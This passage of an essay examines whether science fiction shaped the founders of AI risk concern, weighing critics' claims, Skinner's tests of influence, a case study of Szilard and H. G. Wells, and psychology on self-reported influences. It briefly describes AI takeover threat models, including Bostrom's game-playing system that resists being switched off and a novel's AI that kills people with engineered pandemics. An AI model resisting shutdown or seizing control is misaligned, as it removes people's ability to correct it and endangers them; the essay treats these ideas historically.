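# Did science fiction shape the founders of AI risk concern? The evidence from their reading, citations and testimony

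## The dispute over where worry about AI came from

AI risk concern is the belief that advanced artificial intelligence could escape human control and do catastrophic harm, and that this deserves work now. In the 1990s it was discussed mostly in internet groups. A few writers, donors and academics then founded institutes, held conferences and built a literature on it, and by 2026 senior staff at the companies that build the most capable systems held it openly. One of them, Evan Hubinger, leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals people intend. Fortune (2026) quoted Hubinger, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent.

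Some critics say that people worried about AI got the idea from science fiction, while some of those people say they reached it by argument. Where the idea came from does not settle whether it is true, but it is a question of fact about what particular people read, heard and worked out for themselves.

### The charge of science fiction

*The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile of the philosopher Nick Bostrom (Khatchadourian, 2015), reports an early example. Oren Etzioni, then chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, dismissed the fear of machine intelligence as a "Frankenstein complex", a phrase Isaac Asimov used in his stories for the public's fear of robots. Etzioni's use of a science fiction term doesn't show that his scepticism came from science fiction.

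The remark is weak as a claim about origins, since it names no reader and no book. Etzioni's real disagreement, as he explained it to Khatchadourian, was about timing. He accepted that the field must one day face the questions Bostrom raised, but he had looked at them decades earlier, in a brief paper, and found the problem too remote to think about productively. (The paper was probably *The First Law of Robotics*, another title borrowed from Asimov, which he and Daniel Weld published in 1994.) He said nobody responsible would predict anything remotely like AI within five to ten years. The ten years ended in 2025. In the meantime he had drawn up a list of warning signs that human-level AI was close, including fully self-driving cars and AI doctors. A forum post, *New article from Oren Etzioni*, summarises the list.

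Adam Becker, an astrophysicist turned science journalist, makes the fullest current version of the charge. His book *More Everything Forever* (2025) attacks both the hopeful and the fearful futurism of Silicon Valley. In a podcast interview, MaRS's *Infinity quest*, he called superintelligent AI, meaning AI more capable than any human, "a fairytale, something that comes from science fiction, not science". He also said that language models were reaching the limits of their architecture. That forecast has not proved correct in 2026, but his claim about origins is separate and needs its own evidence.

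Becker has said more about that claim elsewhere, and he treats fiction as one source among several. He told Hendrix (2025), in *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense*, that much of the thinking goes back to eugenics and Christian millenarianism, "filtered through bad readings of science fiction". In Truthdig's *The Mad Religion of Technological Salvation* he named early and mid-twentieth-century science fiction as a source alongside Christian apocalyptic movements. He also described himself there as a science fiction junkie who first met many of these ideas in stories, in high school or earlier, and came to think them bad, so the same reading can evidently also lead to scepticism.

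Other critics use the label differently. A day after the Anthropic employees' statements of September 2026, the computer scientist Cal Newport wrote in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that talk of AI programming better versions of itself recycles a trope from the 1960s and lets people discuss "sci-fi scenarios without actually engaging with relevant technical details". Newport is criticizing the quality of people's reasoning, and whether he is right doesn't depend on whether any Anthropic employee has read a novel.

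*AI doomsters and Dial F for Frankenstein*, a 2026 post on the blog West Coast Stat Views, offers a more specific origin. It argues that the "doomsters" grew out of techno-optimism, whose main intellectual foundation is postwar science fiction, mostly absorbed through films, television and comics. The post singles out a minor Arthur C. Clarke story from 1965. As Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying* summarises the story, an automated global telephone network grows complex enough to become conscious, and humanity dies out. The doomsters supposedly inherited the idea that any sufficiently complex system will spontaneously become conscious, and will be vengeful, eager to dominate and driven to survive.

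This claim is specific enough to check against what the worried people argue, and it fits Bostrom's argument poorly. The machine in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) needs neither human emotions nor consciousness to be dangerous. As Khatchadourian explains the reasoning, even a system whose only objective is to win a game might gather resources and try to stop anyone from turning it off, because both would help it win. Clarke's network would also resist being turned off, but for unrelated reasons.

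The most careful of these writers is the political scientist Henry Farrell, who reviewed Becker's book with approval. Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, describes the ideas as "spun out of a mixture of analytic philosophy and science fiction", which allows both sides to be partly right. Some of his evidence is weak, however. He cites the 660,000-word Harry Potter fan fiction by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known writer on AI risk, but Yudkowsky began it in 2010, ten years after he founded an institute devoted to superhuman AI. The fan fiction shows his tastes but cannot be the source of his ideas.

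The critics argue largely from resemblance and from the fact that the stories came first. They rarely say who read which book, and when. They also disagree about the source of the worry. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier told Khatchadourian that the whole argument was really about religion.

### The reply that it was argument

Etzioni complained in MIT Technology Review that Bostrom's main data in *Superintelligence* on the arrival of human-level AI were surveys of researchers, and he offered a survey of his own to counter them. The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, that Etzioni had missed the reason for the book's impact, which was "its clear explanation" of the danger. Their claim is about why the book persuaded readers, and even if it is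 correct, it leaves open where Bostrom got the idea.

Later defenders have had to respond to the science fiction label. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the label fit how some people talked. He wrote that many people had thought about AI risk "in an analytic and sober way" for years, while some of the least sensible voices of 2023 and 2024 used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction.

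The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz did not concede even that. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, he replied that people who attack "logical arguments that talk plainly about likely physical consequences" for sounding like science fiction are at best matching surface patterns, and that any future with powerful AI will sound like science fiction. This is a fair answer to a critic who relies on resemblance alone, but it doesn't show that the arguments came first.

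Both sides also have an interest in how this history is told. Bostrom told Khatchadourian that cranks, popular media and science fiction had traditionally occupied the subject, and that academics stayed away for fear of the association. People who want colleagues to take the problem seriously therefore have a motive to leave science fiction out of the account, while critics who want to dismiss it have a motive to include it.

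### The four founders

Much of the dispute is about the people whose writing, money or standing established AI risk as a field, and four of these founders matter most here.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer with no degree, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. According to Arc, he hoped to bring about the Singularity, the moment when technological change becomes too rapid to follow. He then decided that the machine he wanted to build could be very hard to control and possibly deadly, and began warning about it instead. Transformer's *Book Review* compares this reversal to Greek tragedy. His institute is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and his 2025 book with its president, Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a blunt popular statement of the case.

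Nick Bostrom is a Swedish philosopher who joined the Extropians, an online group of technological utopians, in 1996. He introduced the concept of existential risk in a 2002 paper and founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Khatchadourian judges that *Superintelligence* was not deeply original, and that Bostrom's contribution was to bring the rigour of analytic philosophy to ideas from the margins of academic thought.

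Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute in the United States. He also donated to Yudkowsky's institute and invested early in the AI companies DeepMind and Anthropic.

Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist at Berkeley, lent credibility to concern about AI risk. He co-wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook, and Khatchadourian described him in 2015 as one of Bostrom's most vocal supporters within AI. His 2019 book, *Human Compatible*, proposes building machines that remain uncertain about what people want.

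### Four beliefs inside one

"AI came from science fiction" is hard to test partly because AI risk concern is a bundle. Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* counts six premises in the argument, starting with the possibility of superintelligence. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares reduces their case to three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists. For tracing where ideas came from, a split into four beliefs is enough:

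- Machines can surpass people. Nothing about the human brain sets a ceiling on what a machine can do.
- Self-improvement could be fast. A machine able to design better machines would set off rapid, repeated improvement, an "intelligence explosion".
- A capable machine with a badly stated goal is dangerous. It would pursue what its makers specified, even where that differs from what they meant.
- The problem deserves work now. If people wait until such machines are close, they may have too little time to solve it.

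Someone could have picked up any one of these ideas from fiction without the others. In Asimov's "The Last Question" (1956), a superintelligent computer corrects and improves itself, but it does so over the whole life of the universe and ends by creating a new cosmos. A reader could come away believing that machines can surpass people and see nothing in that to fear. Change is much faster in Vernor Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), where technology accelerates until nearly everyone vanishes. The survivors argue about whether humanity died or became something greater. The danger of a badly stated goal also appears in stories without computers. Bostrom used genies to explain it to Khatchadourian, since the moral of nearly every genie tale is that a careless wish becomes a curse.

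The belief that the problem deserves work now is the least likely to have come from a story. Runaway computers in films tend to lose at the last minute. In *WarGames* the machine stops just short of nuclear war, and in *2001* an astronaut dismantles HAL. A viewer who trusted those endings would feel no need for decades of preparatory research. Bostrom and Russell argued for early work on other grounds when they spoke to Khatchadourian. Bostrom multiplied a small probability by an enormous loss. Russell pointed to nuclear physics, where Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933 and Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction the next day.

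The other three beliefs also have early statements from scientists. Alan Turing argued in 1951 that computers would probably outstrip their inventors and that people should then expect them to take control. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, held that complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together. The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing, gave the first formal statement of the intelligence explosion in 1965. Good added that people made the point "so seldom outside of science fiction", and that it was sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously. This makes it hard to separate the argument cleanly from fiction, because Good knew the stories contained the idea, but we can't tell from his remark whether he got it from them.

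The critics attack different parts of this list. Becker calls the machine that surpasses people a fairytale, and Newport calls rapid self-improvement a trope. Etzioni later explained that he objected to doing the work now. The list does not include the spontaneous awakening in Clarke's story.

### What counts as fiction

Fiction here means any story that its author presents as invented, including novels, short stories, films, television, comics and fairy tales. Fairy tales, such as stories about genies, are included even though the critics' charge is about science fiction.

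Some books that argue AI is dangerous also contain fiction. *Superintelligence* opens with a fable about sparrows who go looking for an owl's egg before they have learned how to tame an owl. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes a three-chapter story about an AI, Sable, that reduces the human population with engineered pandemics. The New Statesman's reviewer (2025) thought those the best chapters and called the book as much science fiction as polemic. Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote these stories to explain beliefs they already held, so the stories cannot be the source of their own worry, though they might explain why some readers worry.

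Nonfiction by novelists is harder to classify. Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, popularised the word "Singularity" in a 1993 essay that he presented at a NASA symposium. He had been using the same idea in his novels for years, so someone who read only the essay might have absorbed a novelist's conception without reading a novel. Critics such as the science fiction author Charles Stross also write nonfiction, and he has argued in Scientific American that the ideology of tech billionaires descends from early science fiction magazines.

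The dispute depends heavily on how Vinge's essay is classified. If it counts as fiction, almost everyone who took up the Singularity in the 1990s got it from fiction, and the critics are right by definition. Counting it as ordinary nonfiction hides a plausible route from the novels into the field. It is better to record such essays as nonfiction, note that a novelist wrote them, and ask separately whether the idea began in the novelist's stories or in the technical literature he also read.

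## What it means for a story to influence an idea

People who say that worry about AI "came from" science fiction can mean different things. Someone might have taken a belief from a novel, or only a word for something they already believed. The belief might also merely resemble an idea in the novel. Each of these claims needs its own kind of evidence, and establishing one does not establish the others.

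### Ten relations between a story and an idea

Most of the examples here come from outside AI, where less hangs on the answer.

- Precedence: a story contained an idea before a thinker stated it. E. M. Forster described people who live alone in rooms and talk through screens in 1909, decades before engineers built video calls.
- Exposure: a person read or saw the story before holding the idea. A child who watches *Jaws* has met the idea that sharks hunt swimmers, whatever the child goes on to believe.
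- Source of a claim: the person believes something because the story contained it. An adult who thinks sharks routinely hunt swimmers, and whose only evidence is *Jaws*, took the claim from the film.
- Prompt: the story drew the person's attention to a subject, and the person then learned about it elsewhere. After watching *WarGames* in 1983, Ronald Reagan asked his top general whether a stranger could really break into military computers.
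- Motive for a career: the story made someone want to work on a subject. The rocket pioneer Robert Goddard wrote to H. G. Wells that *The War of the Worlds*, which he read at sixteen, had started him on his life's work.
- Supply of vocabulary: people took a word from the story. "Robot" comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which few robot engineers have read.
- Illustration: someone uses the story to explain an idea they already held, as Bostrom does with his sparrows and their owl.
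- Foil: someone cites the story as what the danger is not. A researcher might open a talk by saying that the problem looks nothing like *The Terminator*.
- Common cause: the story and the idea resemble each other because both come from some third thing. Novelists and military planners of the 1950s both imagined the world after a nuclear war, because both knew about Hiroshima.
- Coincidence: the resemblance is an accident. Morgan Robertson published a novella in 1898 about a liner called the *Titan* that hits an iceberg in the North Atlantic, fourteen years before the *Titanic* did.

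A story influenced a person's idea if, without the story, the person would have held the idea later, differently or not at all. A story can do this by giving someone the idea, prompting them to think of it, motivating them, or supplying a word they borrow. Using a story as an illustration or a foil is weaker evidence of influence, because people who already hold an idea look for stories that explain it. One story can play several of these roles for the same reader. It is usually more useful to ask which of a person's beliefs or actions a novel changed than whether it influenced them.

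### Skinner's conditions

Historians of political thought often explain one thinker by the influence of another, for example by tracing part of John Locke's politics to Thomas Hobbes. Quentin Skinner (1966) argued in *The Limits of Historical Explanations* that they can rarely back up such claims. He accepted that a historian can disprove a claim of influence, for instance by showing that the supposed influence lived later than the person influenced, but proving one is much harder. The two writers have to be too alike for chance, and the likeness has to lie in something characteristic of the earlier one, since otherwise another writer with similar views could just as well be the source. Finding more likenesses helps only up to a point. If every idea in Locke appeared in Hobbes in identical words, the historian would have found copying rather than influence.

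Skinner did not think a writer's own word settled whether they had been influenced. Henry James acknowledged a debt to Jane Austen, but a writer who says this may have picked up the views from someone in between, may want to be associated with a famous name, or may be hiding a more relevant but less interesting source. Skinner saw no procedure for choosing among these explanations, and he concluded that claims of influence could never be better than "a bet or guess".

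He followed this with *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas* (1969), the essay usually cited for his test. Under the familiar form of the test, a historian can attribute an idea in writer B's work to the influence of writer A only if B knew A's work, could not have found the idea in any other writer, and could not have reached it alone. Skinner argued that even the supposed influence of Hobbes on Locke fails this test.

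The requirement that B knew A's work is the easiest to check, since a letter, a citation or a diary entry is enough to show it. It is too narrow, though, if it means that B must have read A. People pick up the plots and ideas of novels from friends who have read them, and Skinner raised the possibility of such go-betweens. He also thought a writer's influence might come from a chance remark, or from someone's misunderstanding of one. Proof that B never read A therefore rules out direct influence but not indirect influence, which reaches a person through other people or texts.

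The requirement that B could not have found the idea elsewhere guards against mistaking similarity for causation. Carvalho (2023), in *Sur l'influence en histoire des idées*, finds this mistake on both sides of a dispute over the sources of the French Declaration of the Rights of Man and of the Citizen of 1789. The German jurist Georg Jellinek compared its text with the bills of rights of the American states and concluded that these were its main source. The French political scientist Émile Boutmy replied by comparing it with the philosophers of the French Enlightenment, especially Rousseau, and found similarities there too. Historians now see the Declaration as a compromise among many sources, which nobody could have learned by comparing similar passages.

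But the historian wants to know where B found the idea, and the requirement only tests where B could have found it. If a man changes his route because his neighbour tells him a bridge is closed, the neighbour influenced him, even if he could have heard the news on the radio an hour later. The requirement also gives odd results when many stories share an idea. If someone has read ten novels about runaway machines, no single novel passes, because the idea was also in the other nine, even if the ten together were decisive. When critics blame science fiction as a whole, it is fairer to ask whether the person could have found the idea outside fiction. For the intelligence explosion, that was possible from 1965 onward, when Good's paper appeared.

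Almost nobody can meet the requirement that B could not have reached the idea alone. Able people often reach the same idea separately, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus, and a historian can hardly prove that a particular clever person could not have done so. The requirement also makes it harder to count people as influenced the cleverer they are, so Bostrom or Stuart Russell could have read any amount of science fiction without meeting it.

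### A looser standard

The obvious objection to the test is that hardly any influence passes it, including the influences on Skinner himself. In a career interview with Koikkalainen and Syrjämäki, he said that he had once known many passages of a book by the philosopher Bertrand Russell almost by heart, and that Russell remained his model for academic prose. Elsewhere he has called the philosopher R. G. Collingwood a major influence. There is no reason to doubt these statements. Yet plenty of other philosophers wrote well, and Skinner might have reached some of Collingwood's views unaided, so neither influence would meet his own conditions. He later conceded that his early attacks on other historians had been ill-judged.

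Carvalho takes a more workable definition from the political scientist James March, in which influence is the difference between what a person would predictably have done and what the person actually did. Applied to ideas, this means a story influenced a reader who would otherwise have reached the belief "later, differently or not at all". A reader who would have reached the same belief ten years later without the novel counts as influenced. So does one who would have worried about machines anyway, but about unemployment rather than extinction.

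This standard has problems too. Nobody can observe what a person would have thought without a certain book, so the historian has to estimate it from what the person already believed, what other sources they could reach, and what similar people who had not read the book came to think. "Later" also has to mean more than a few days, or every conversation would count. And the standard gives the wrong answer when another cause would have had the same effect. Someone who took an idea from one novel, but would have met it in another a week later, would have believed much the same thing without the first, so the standard would find that the first had little or no influence. The remedy is again to ask about all the fiction the person read rather than a single title.

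Such estimates are still uncertain, as Skinner would presumably say, but some are much more reliable than others, and a historian can say which evidence makes an estimate more likely to be right.

### Leo Szilard reads H. G. Wells

Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction, left an unusually good record of what he read and when. He kept his correspondence in folders marked "History" and recorded his recollections on tape around 1960. He also named a novel he had read, H. G. Wells's *The World Set Free*.

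Wells wrote *The World Set Free* in 1913 and published it in 1914. In the novel, scientists learn to release atomic energy in 1933 and industry adopts it. In the 1950s, atomic bombs destroy the major cities in a world war, and the survivors set up a world government. In *Reminiscences*, a transcript his widow helped edit after his death, Szilard (1968) recalled reading the book in Berlin in 1932, when he was not working in nuclear physics. It made "a very great impression" on him, but he took it as fiction and did not start wondering whether such things could happen. In *England 1933*, a memoir draft he wrote in 1960, he likewise said it had not occurred to him that he was reading a prophecy that might come true.

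The idea of a nuclear chain reaction came to Leo Szilard in London in September 1933, after he read a newspaper report of Rutherford's "moonshine" remark. He was thinking about it on a walk when he stopped at a red light on Southampton Row. As he crossed, he saw that if some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough mass of it could sustain a chain reaction. One neutron splits one atom and frees two neutrons, those split two atoms and free four, and so on. After eighty doublings the number is about 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. The mass has to be large because in a small lump too many neutrons escape through the surface for the doubling to continue.

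Szilard cannot have got the idea of a neutron chain reaction from Wells, because James Chadwick discovered the neutron in 1932, eighteen years after *The World Set Free* came out. Wells took his physics from a popular book on radium by the chemist Frederick Soddy, and his bombs run on an invented element, Carolinum, which goes on exploding for weeks. The novel did not help Szilard find a real material either. He first suspected beryllium, because a published figure for the mass of helium was wrong, and later tried indium. In December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent on the chain reaction, since he could not make it work. A few weeks later he heard that German chemists had split uranium, and he cancelled the withdrawal.

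Once they knew about fission, Enrico Fermi in New York and Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris each worked out without Szilard's help that uranium might sustain a chain reaction, as Szilard himself says.

It is harder to tell whether Wells drew Szilard to the subject. In 1933 he was close to leaving physics for biology. Explaining on the tape why he stayed, he begins with the novel but says that it did not set him thinking. He then recalls a conversation in Berlin in 1932, the year he read the novel, with Otto Mandl, the timber merchant who had bought the right to publish Wells in German. Mandl believed that humanity could escape endless wars only by trying to leave the earth. Szilard answered that if he wanted to help with that, he would go into nuclear physics, because only atomic energy could take people out of the solar system. So he did speak of atomic energy as a real prospect that year.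 But he insists that he had stopped thinking about both the book and the conversation until he read Rutherford's speech. He says the chain reaction and the discovery of artificial radioactivity made physics too exciting to leave. By his own account, Rutherford's speech was the prompt, and Wells may have been a background influence.

The best evidence that fiction influenced Szilard is the secrecy of his chain reaction patent. He began filing patents in March 1934, and he assigned this one to the Admiralty because that was the only way to keep a British patent secret. He explained on the tape that he knew what a chain reaction would mean "because I had read H. G. Wells". His decision to file a patent can be explained without Wells. In 2014 MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, commissioned an interview about Szilard's efforts to prepare for nuclear weapons. The expert said that physicists of Szilard's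 generation had begun to use patents to control their work and steer the profits back into science, and that Szilard was already a prolific filer. Secret patents, however, were unusual.

In January 1957, three years before he made the first of the 1960 drafts, Szilard explained the secrecy without mentioning Wells. He wrote to Samuel Glasstone, a writer on nuclear science, that he had wanted secrecy because he was convinced a working chain reaction could set off violent explosions. The two explanations are compatible, since Wells might have been the reason he took the explosions so seriously. But a physicist could have inferred the possibility of a bomb from a runaway release of energy without reading Wells. Szilard also let a second patent, on making radioactive elements, be published in 1935, which is consistent with his keeping secret only what he judged dangerous.

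Only one document from the time connects Szilard with Wells. It is a letter of 17 March 1934 to Sir Hugo Hirst, chairman of the General Electric Company, a British manufacturer unrelated to the American firm (Szilard's correspondence with the General Electric Company, 1934). Szilard had begun filing his patents five days earlier. He enclosed some pages of Wells for Hirst's amusement and remarked on how early Wells had written them. Borrowing Rutherford's word, he wrote that all this was of course moonshine, but that on industrial uses "the forecast of the writers may prove to be more accurate" than that of the scientists.

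The letter is good evidence that Szilard had the novel in mind while he was deciding what to do with his patents. It does not confirm that he read it in 1932, before he had the idea; the only evidence for that is his later account. The letter also fits poorly with the "very great impression" he later said the book made on him. He recommended three paragraphs about the new source of energy to Hirst and called the other parts of the book, which include the atomic war, rather boring. This may have been tact, since he hoped to interest an industrialist and had good reason not to mention bombs. Even so, the only use he demonstrably made of Wells in 1934 was to illustrate an idea he already had and wanted to promote.

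His later memories also tend to make the novel seem more prophetic than it was. On the tape he said that Wells had set the discovery of artificial radioactivity in 1933, "the year in which it actually occurred", although Irène and Frédéric Joliot-Curie announced it in early 1934. In the draft he dated the novel itself to 1933, perhaps confusing it with *The Shape of Things to Come*, which Wells published that year. These are small errors, but he made them after Hiroshima, when anyone would have been struck by how much Wells got right.

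A rival explanation for Szilard's caution, and the one that seems strongest, is his temperament. He had been acting early on bad news since before he read the novel. In 1930 he heard that the president of the German Reichsbank had tied reparations to the return of Germany's colonies, concluded that the country was heading for trouble, and moved all his money to Switzerland. In early 1933 he kept two packed suitcases in his room in Berlin. He left on a nearly empty train, and the next day the Nazis stopped the same train at the border and interrogated the passengers. Richard Rhodes, in *Moonshine*, the opening chapter of *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986), writes that Szilard's deepest ambition was "somehow to save the world". His temperament might well be a common cause, leading him both to enjoy a novel about atomic war and to hide a dangerous patent, without the novel having caused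 him to hide it.

The events of 1939 fit either reading. In another draft, *America 1938 through November 1940*, Szilard wrote that when he learned of fission he said to himself, "H.G. Wells, here we come!" He then tried to persuade physicists outside Germany to keep their results secret. Fermi's first response was "Nuts!", because he put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10 percent. Isidor Rabi told him that 10 percent was not a remote possibility if it meant that they might die of it. Fermi and Szilard both thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing the possibility down and Szilard by preparing for it. Szilard's account doesn't establish that Wells explains this difference, since Edward Teller also favoured secrecy, and nothing in the account shows that Teller had read the novel or that Fermi had not.

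On Skinner's conditions, Wells did not influence Szilard. Szilard knew the book, but he could have found the idea of atomic weapons elsewhere, for example in Soddy, and he could have worked out the danger for himself. On the looser standard, Wells may have influenced him. Without the novel, Szilard would have had the same physics, probably on the same day, but he might have been somewhat slower to think of cities in ruins, or less firm about secrecy. His remark on the tape is evidence for that, but it is a single remark made a quarter of a century later. A note from 1934 in which he gave Wells as his reason would be much stronger evidence.

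Retellings tend to lose these distinctions. New World Encyclopedia's *Leó Szilárd* says the novel's atomic bombs inspired Szilard to be the first scientist to seriously examine the science behind nuclear weapons, though he twice denied almost exactly that.

### The argument from precedence

Without Szilard's tapes and letters, we could easily infer that physicists got the idea of atomic bombs from Wells, because he described them in 1914 and physicists began working towards them after 1933. Many claims about science fiction and AI rely on the same kind of inference, including the one about Clarke's telephone network.

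Vernor Vinge is a more plausible example. After Vinge died in 2024, the economics blogger Noah Smith wrote a tribute on his blog Noahpinion, *Go read some Vernor Vinge*, which said that Vinge's extrapolations are the basis of nearly everything people now think about the Singularity. Smith cited two essays, from 1983 and 1993, that he said contain "basically all of the concepts" that AI engineers, effective altruists and rationalists still argue about. He also found later themes in Vinge's fiction, such as the AIs in the novella "True Names" (1981), which improve themselves relentlessly, take over computer systems and constantly seek more computing power.

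A tribute does not have to meet a historian's standards, and Smith may be right. But he infers influence from evidence that Vinge came first, and he names no one who changed their mind after reading the essays. To establish influence, a historian would need to know who read Vinge, when they read him, and what they thought about machine intelligence beforehand.

Rival sources matter as well. Smith himself says that the mathematician John von Neumann imagined an intelligence explosion first, and Good's paper came before both essays. Vinge knew this and quoted Good at length in the 1993 essay. A person who believed in an intelligence explosion in 2000 might have got the idea from Vinge, from Good directly, or from Good by way of Vinge. Vinge would get credit for the idea only in the first case, though in the last he would get credit for passing it on.

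The claim that the essays contain all the concepts also depends on how loosely one describes those concepts. In *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas*, Skinner mocked historians who praise old writers for "anticipating" later ones. In one of his examples, modern scholars argued over whether Marsilius of Padua, a fourteenth-century writer, held the doctrine of the separation of powers, because he had made some remarks, taken from Aristotle, on the different roles of a ruler and a sovereign people. But that doctrine grew out of a debate about the fall of the Roman Republic that took place after his time. Similarly, anyone who knows today's arguments about AI will easily recognise them in Vinge's 1993 essay, sometimes in passages where he meant something vaguer.

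Distinctive details are better evidence of influence than general themes. Many people could have thought of machines that improve themselves, but far fewer would have called the result "the Singularity". Someone who used that word in Vinge's sense in the 1990s had very probably read him or talked to someone who had. Even so, they may have had the idea before they learned the word. To find out whether this was true of Yudkowsky, who put the word in the name of his institute, we need to compare what he wrote before and after he read Vinge.

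## How far people can report the sources of their ideas: Stuart Russell

Most of what we know about the founders' reading comes from the founders themselves, often in interviews decades later. Leo Szilard kept his letters and tried to be accurate, yet he didn't mention Wells when he explained his secret patent in 1957, but did in 1960. Stuart Russell is a good founder to begin with because he has told interviewers about the sources of his ideas many times, and some of what he says can be checked against textbooks, talks and articles of known date. How far to trust his account depends on whether people can tell what influenced their own thinking, which psychologists have studied by experiment.

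### The reasons people give

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the classic case that people often cannot report what influenced their judgments in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their experiments, 52 passers-by in a shop compared four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best. The pairs were identical, but 40 percent chose the one on the far right and 12 percent the one on the far left. People explained their choice by the knit or the weave. Nobody mentioned the position, and when the interviewers suggested it, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

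They also drew on the psychologist Norman Maier's 1931 experiment. He hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for one person to reach both, and asked people to tie them together. The solution was to attach a weight to one cord and set it swinging. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and made a cord sway, as if by accident, and they typically solved the problem within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third of them credited the swaying cord. One, a professor of psychology, said the answer came with an image of monkeys swinging through trees.

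People can also report an influence that was not there. Nisbett and Wilson gave about 150 students a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby, with descriptive passages removed from some copies. The cuts made no measurable difference to the scene's emotional effect, but most students who had read the passages said the passages had added to it.

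Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often infer the causes of their judgments from common ideas about what influences people, rather than observing those causes directly. In several of the experiments, outsiders who heard only a description of the situation guessed the same causes that the participants reported. This gives a check on testimony about where an idea came from, which people usually give years later. If a stranger could have guessed the source, the speaker may have guessed it too.

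Critics have since narrowed the result. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal reports as data* (1980) that people accurately report what they are currently attending to, and go wrong mainly when they have to reconstruct it. Ben Newell and David Shanks criticised the stocking experiment itself in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014). They argued that shoppers probably looked along the row and compared each pair with the last. If so, position affected their choice only through those comparisons, and shoppers who denied choosing by position were telling the truth. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Adam Morris and colleagues found that when people chose between options that differed in several respects, their accounts of how they had weighed these matched their choices rather well.

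A novel is easier to notice than the position of a pair of stockings, so people probably overlook an important book less often than the 1977 experiments suggest. But the participants were all explaining choices they had made minutes before. A founder asked about childhood reading has to reconstruct events from forty years ago, which Ericsson and Simon themselves say people do badly.

### Learning facts from stories

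People also lose track of where they learned things. Elizabeth Marsh, Michelle Meade and Henry Roediger (2003), in *Learning facts from fiction*, gave students short stories whose characters mentioned facts in passing. A story might give a fact correctly, replace it with a plausible error, or leave it out. On a later general knowledge test, students who had read the correct version gave more right answers, and students who had read the error often repeated it. They also tended to believe they had known these answers before the experiment.

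It is hard to stop readers from picking up errors in fiction. In *Learning errors from fiction* (2006), Marsh and Lisa Fazio warned readers that the stories contained mistakes, but the warning didn't help. Readers did better, though not perfectly, when they had to press a key every time they noticed an error. In *Creating illusions of knowledge* (2013), Fazio, Marsh and colleagues tested people on the facts two weeks before giving them the stories. People then repeated errors from the stories even on questions they had earlier answered correctly and with high confidence. In *Persuasive effects of fictional narratives increase over time* (2007), Markus Appel and Tobias Richter found that a story's false claims influenced readers' beliefs more after two weeks than immediately.

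These studies tested small facts, such as who invented the light bulb, over days or weeks. People don't pick up the belief that advanced AI could escape human control in quite the same way, because they also have to find it plausible. But someone who absorbed the idea from stories as a child might meet the argument later, feel that it had always been obvious, and sincerely deny that the stories had any influence. Someone else who reached the idea through technical work might, when asked about robot stories, wrongly conclude that the stories were a cause.

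### Which statements to trust

An early statement is better evidence than a late one because the speaker has had less time to forget events or rearrange them to fit the outcome. After Hiroshima, Szilard remembered Wells as more prophetic than he had been. The best evidence is a dated document from the time.

A specific statement is also better evidence, because a named book or scene can be checked. Vividness doesn't make a statement better evidence, as the example of the professor's monkeys shows.

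A volunteered statement deserves more trust than an answer to a leading question. An interviewer who asks whether a film inspired a scientist has already suggested a cause, and the scientist only has to agree or disagree.

The last rule is to trust statements that go against the speaker's interest, and scientists worried about AI usually have an interest in playing down fiction. Russell is wary of being associated with it, and told Fortson that he won't give an interview unless the outlet promises not to illustrate the piece with a Terminator. But he uses fiction when it serves his purpose. In 2017 he and the Future of Life Institute released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of tiny armed drones hunt down student protesters and members of Congress.

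Journalists have the opposite incentive, because their readers know the films. A profile of Russell, *Artificial intelligence. Fears of an AI pioneer*, opens with the robots of *R.U.R.* and the computer HAL. Poole (2019), reviewing *Human Compatible* in the Spectator, asks how worried people should be about a "Skynet-like AI", a reference to the network in the *Terminator* films. When fiction comes up in an interview, it therefore matters whether the journalist or the interviewee mentioned it first.

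Denials of influence are also weaker evidence than admissions, because people who say that no book influenced them can only be reporting that they noticed no influence. Someone who names a book as an influence has at least told us that they know it.

### A childhood of science fiction

Russell's plainest statement about science fiction comes from a Daily Telegraph interview by Harry de Quetteville that Gulf News reprinted. The reprint shows no date, but it discusses Russell's 2019 book and describes General Sir Nick Carter as the current head of the British armed forces, a post he left in November 2021, so the interview dates from between 2019 and November 2021. In *Will AI rule the world?*, de Quetteville writes that the discovery that Russell's own field posed a potential risk to his own species "was no great shock" to him, and then quotes Russell: "I read a lot of science-fiction as a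 child."

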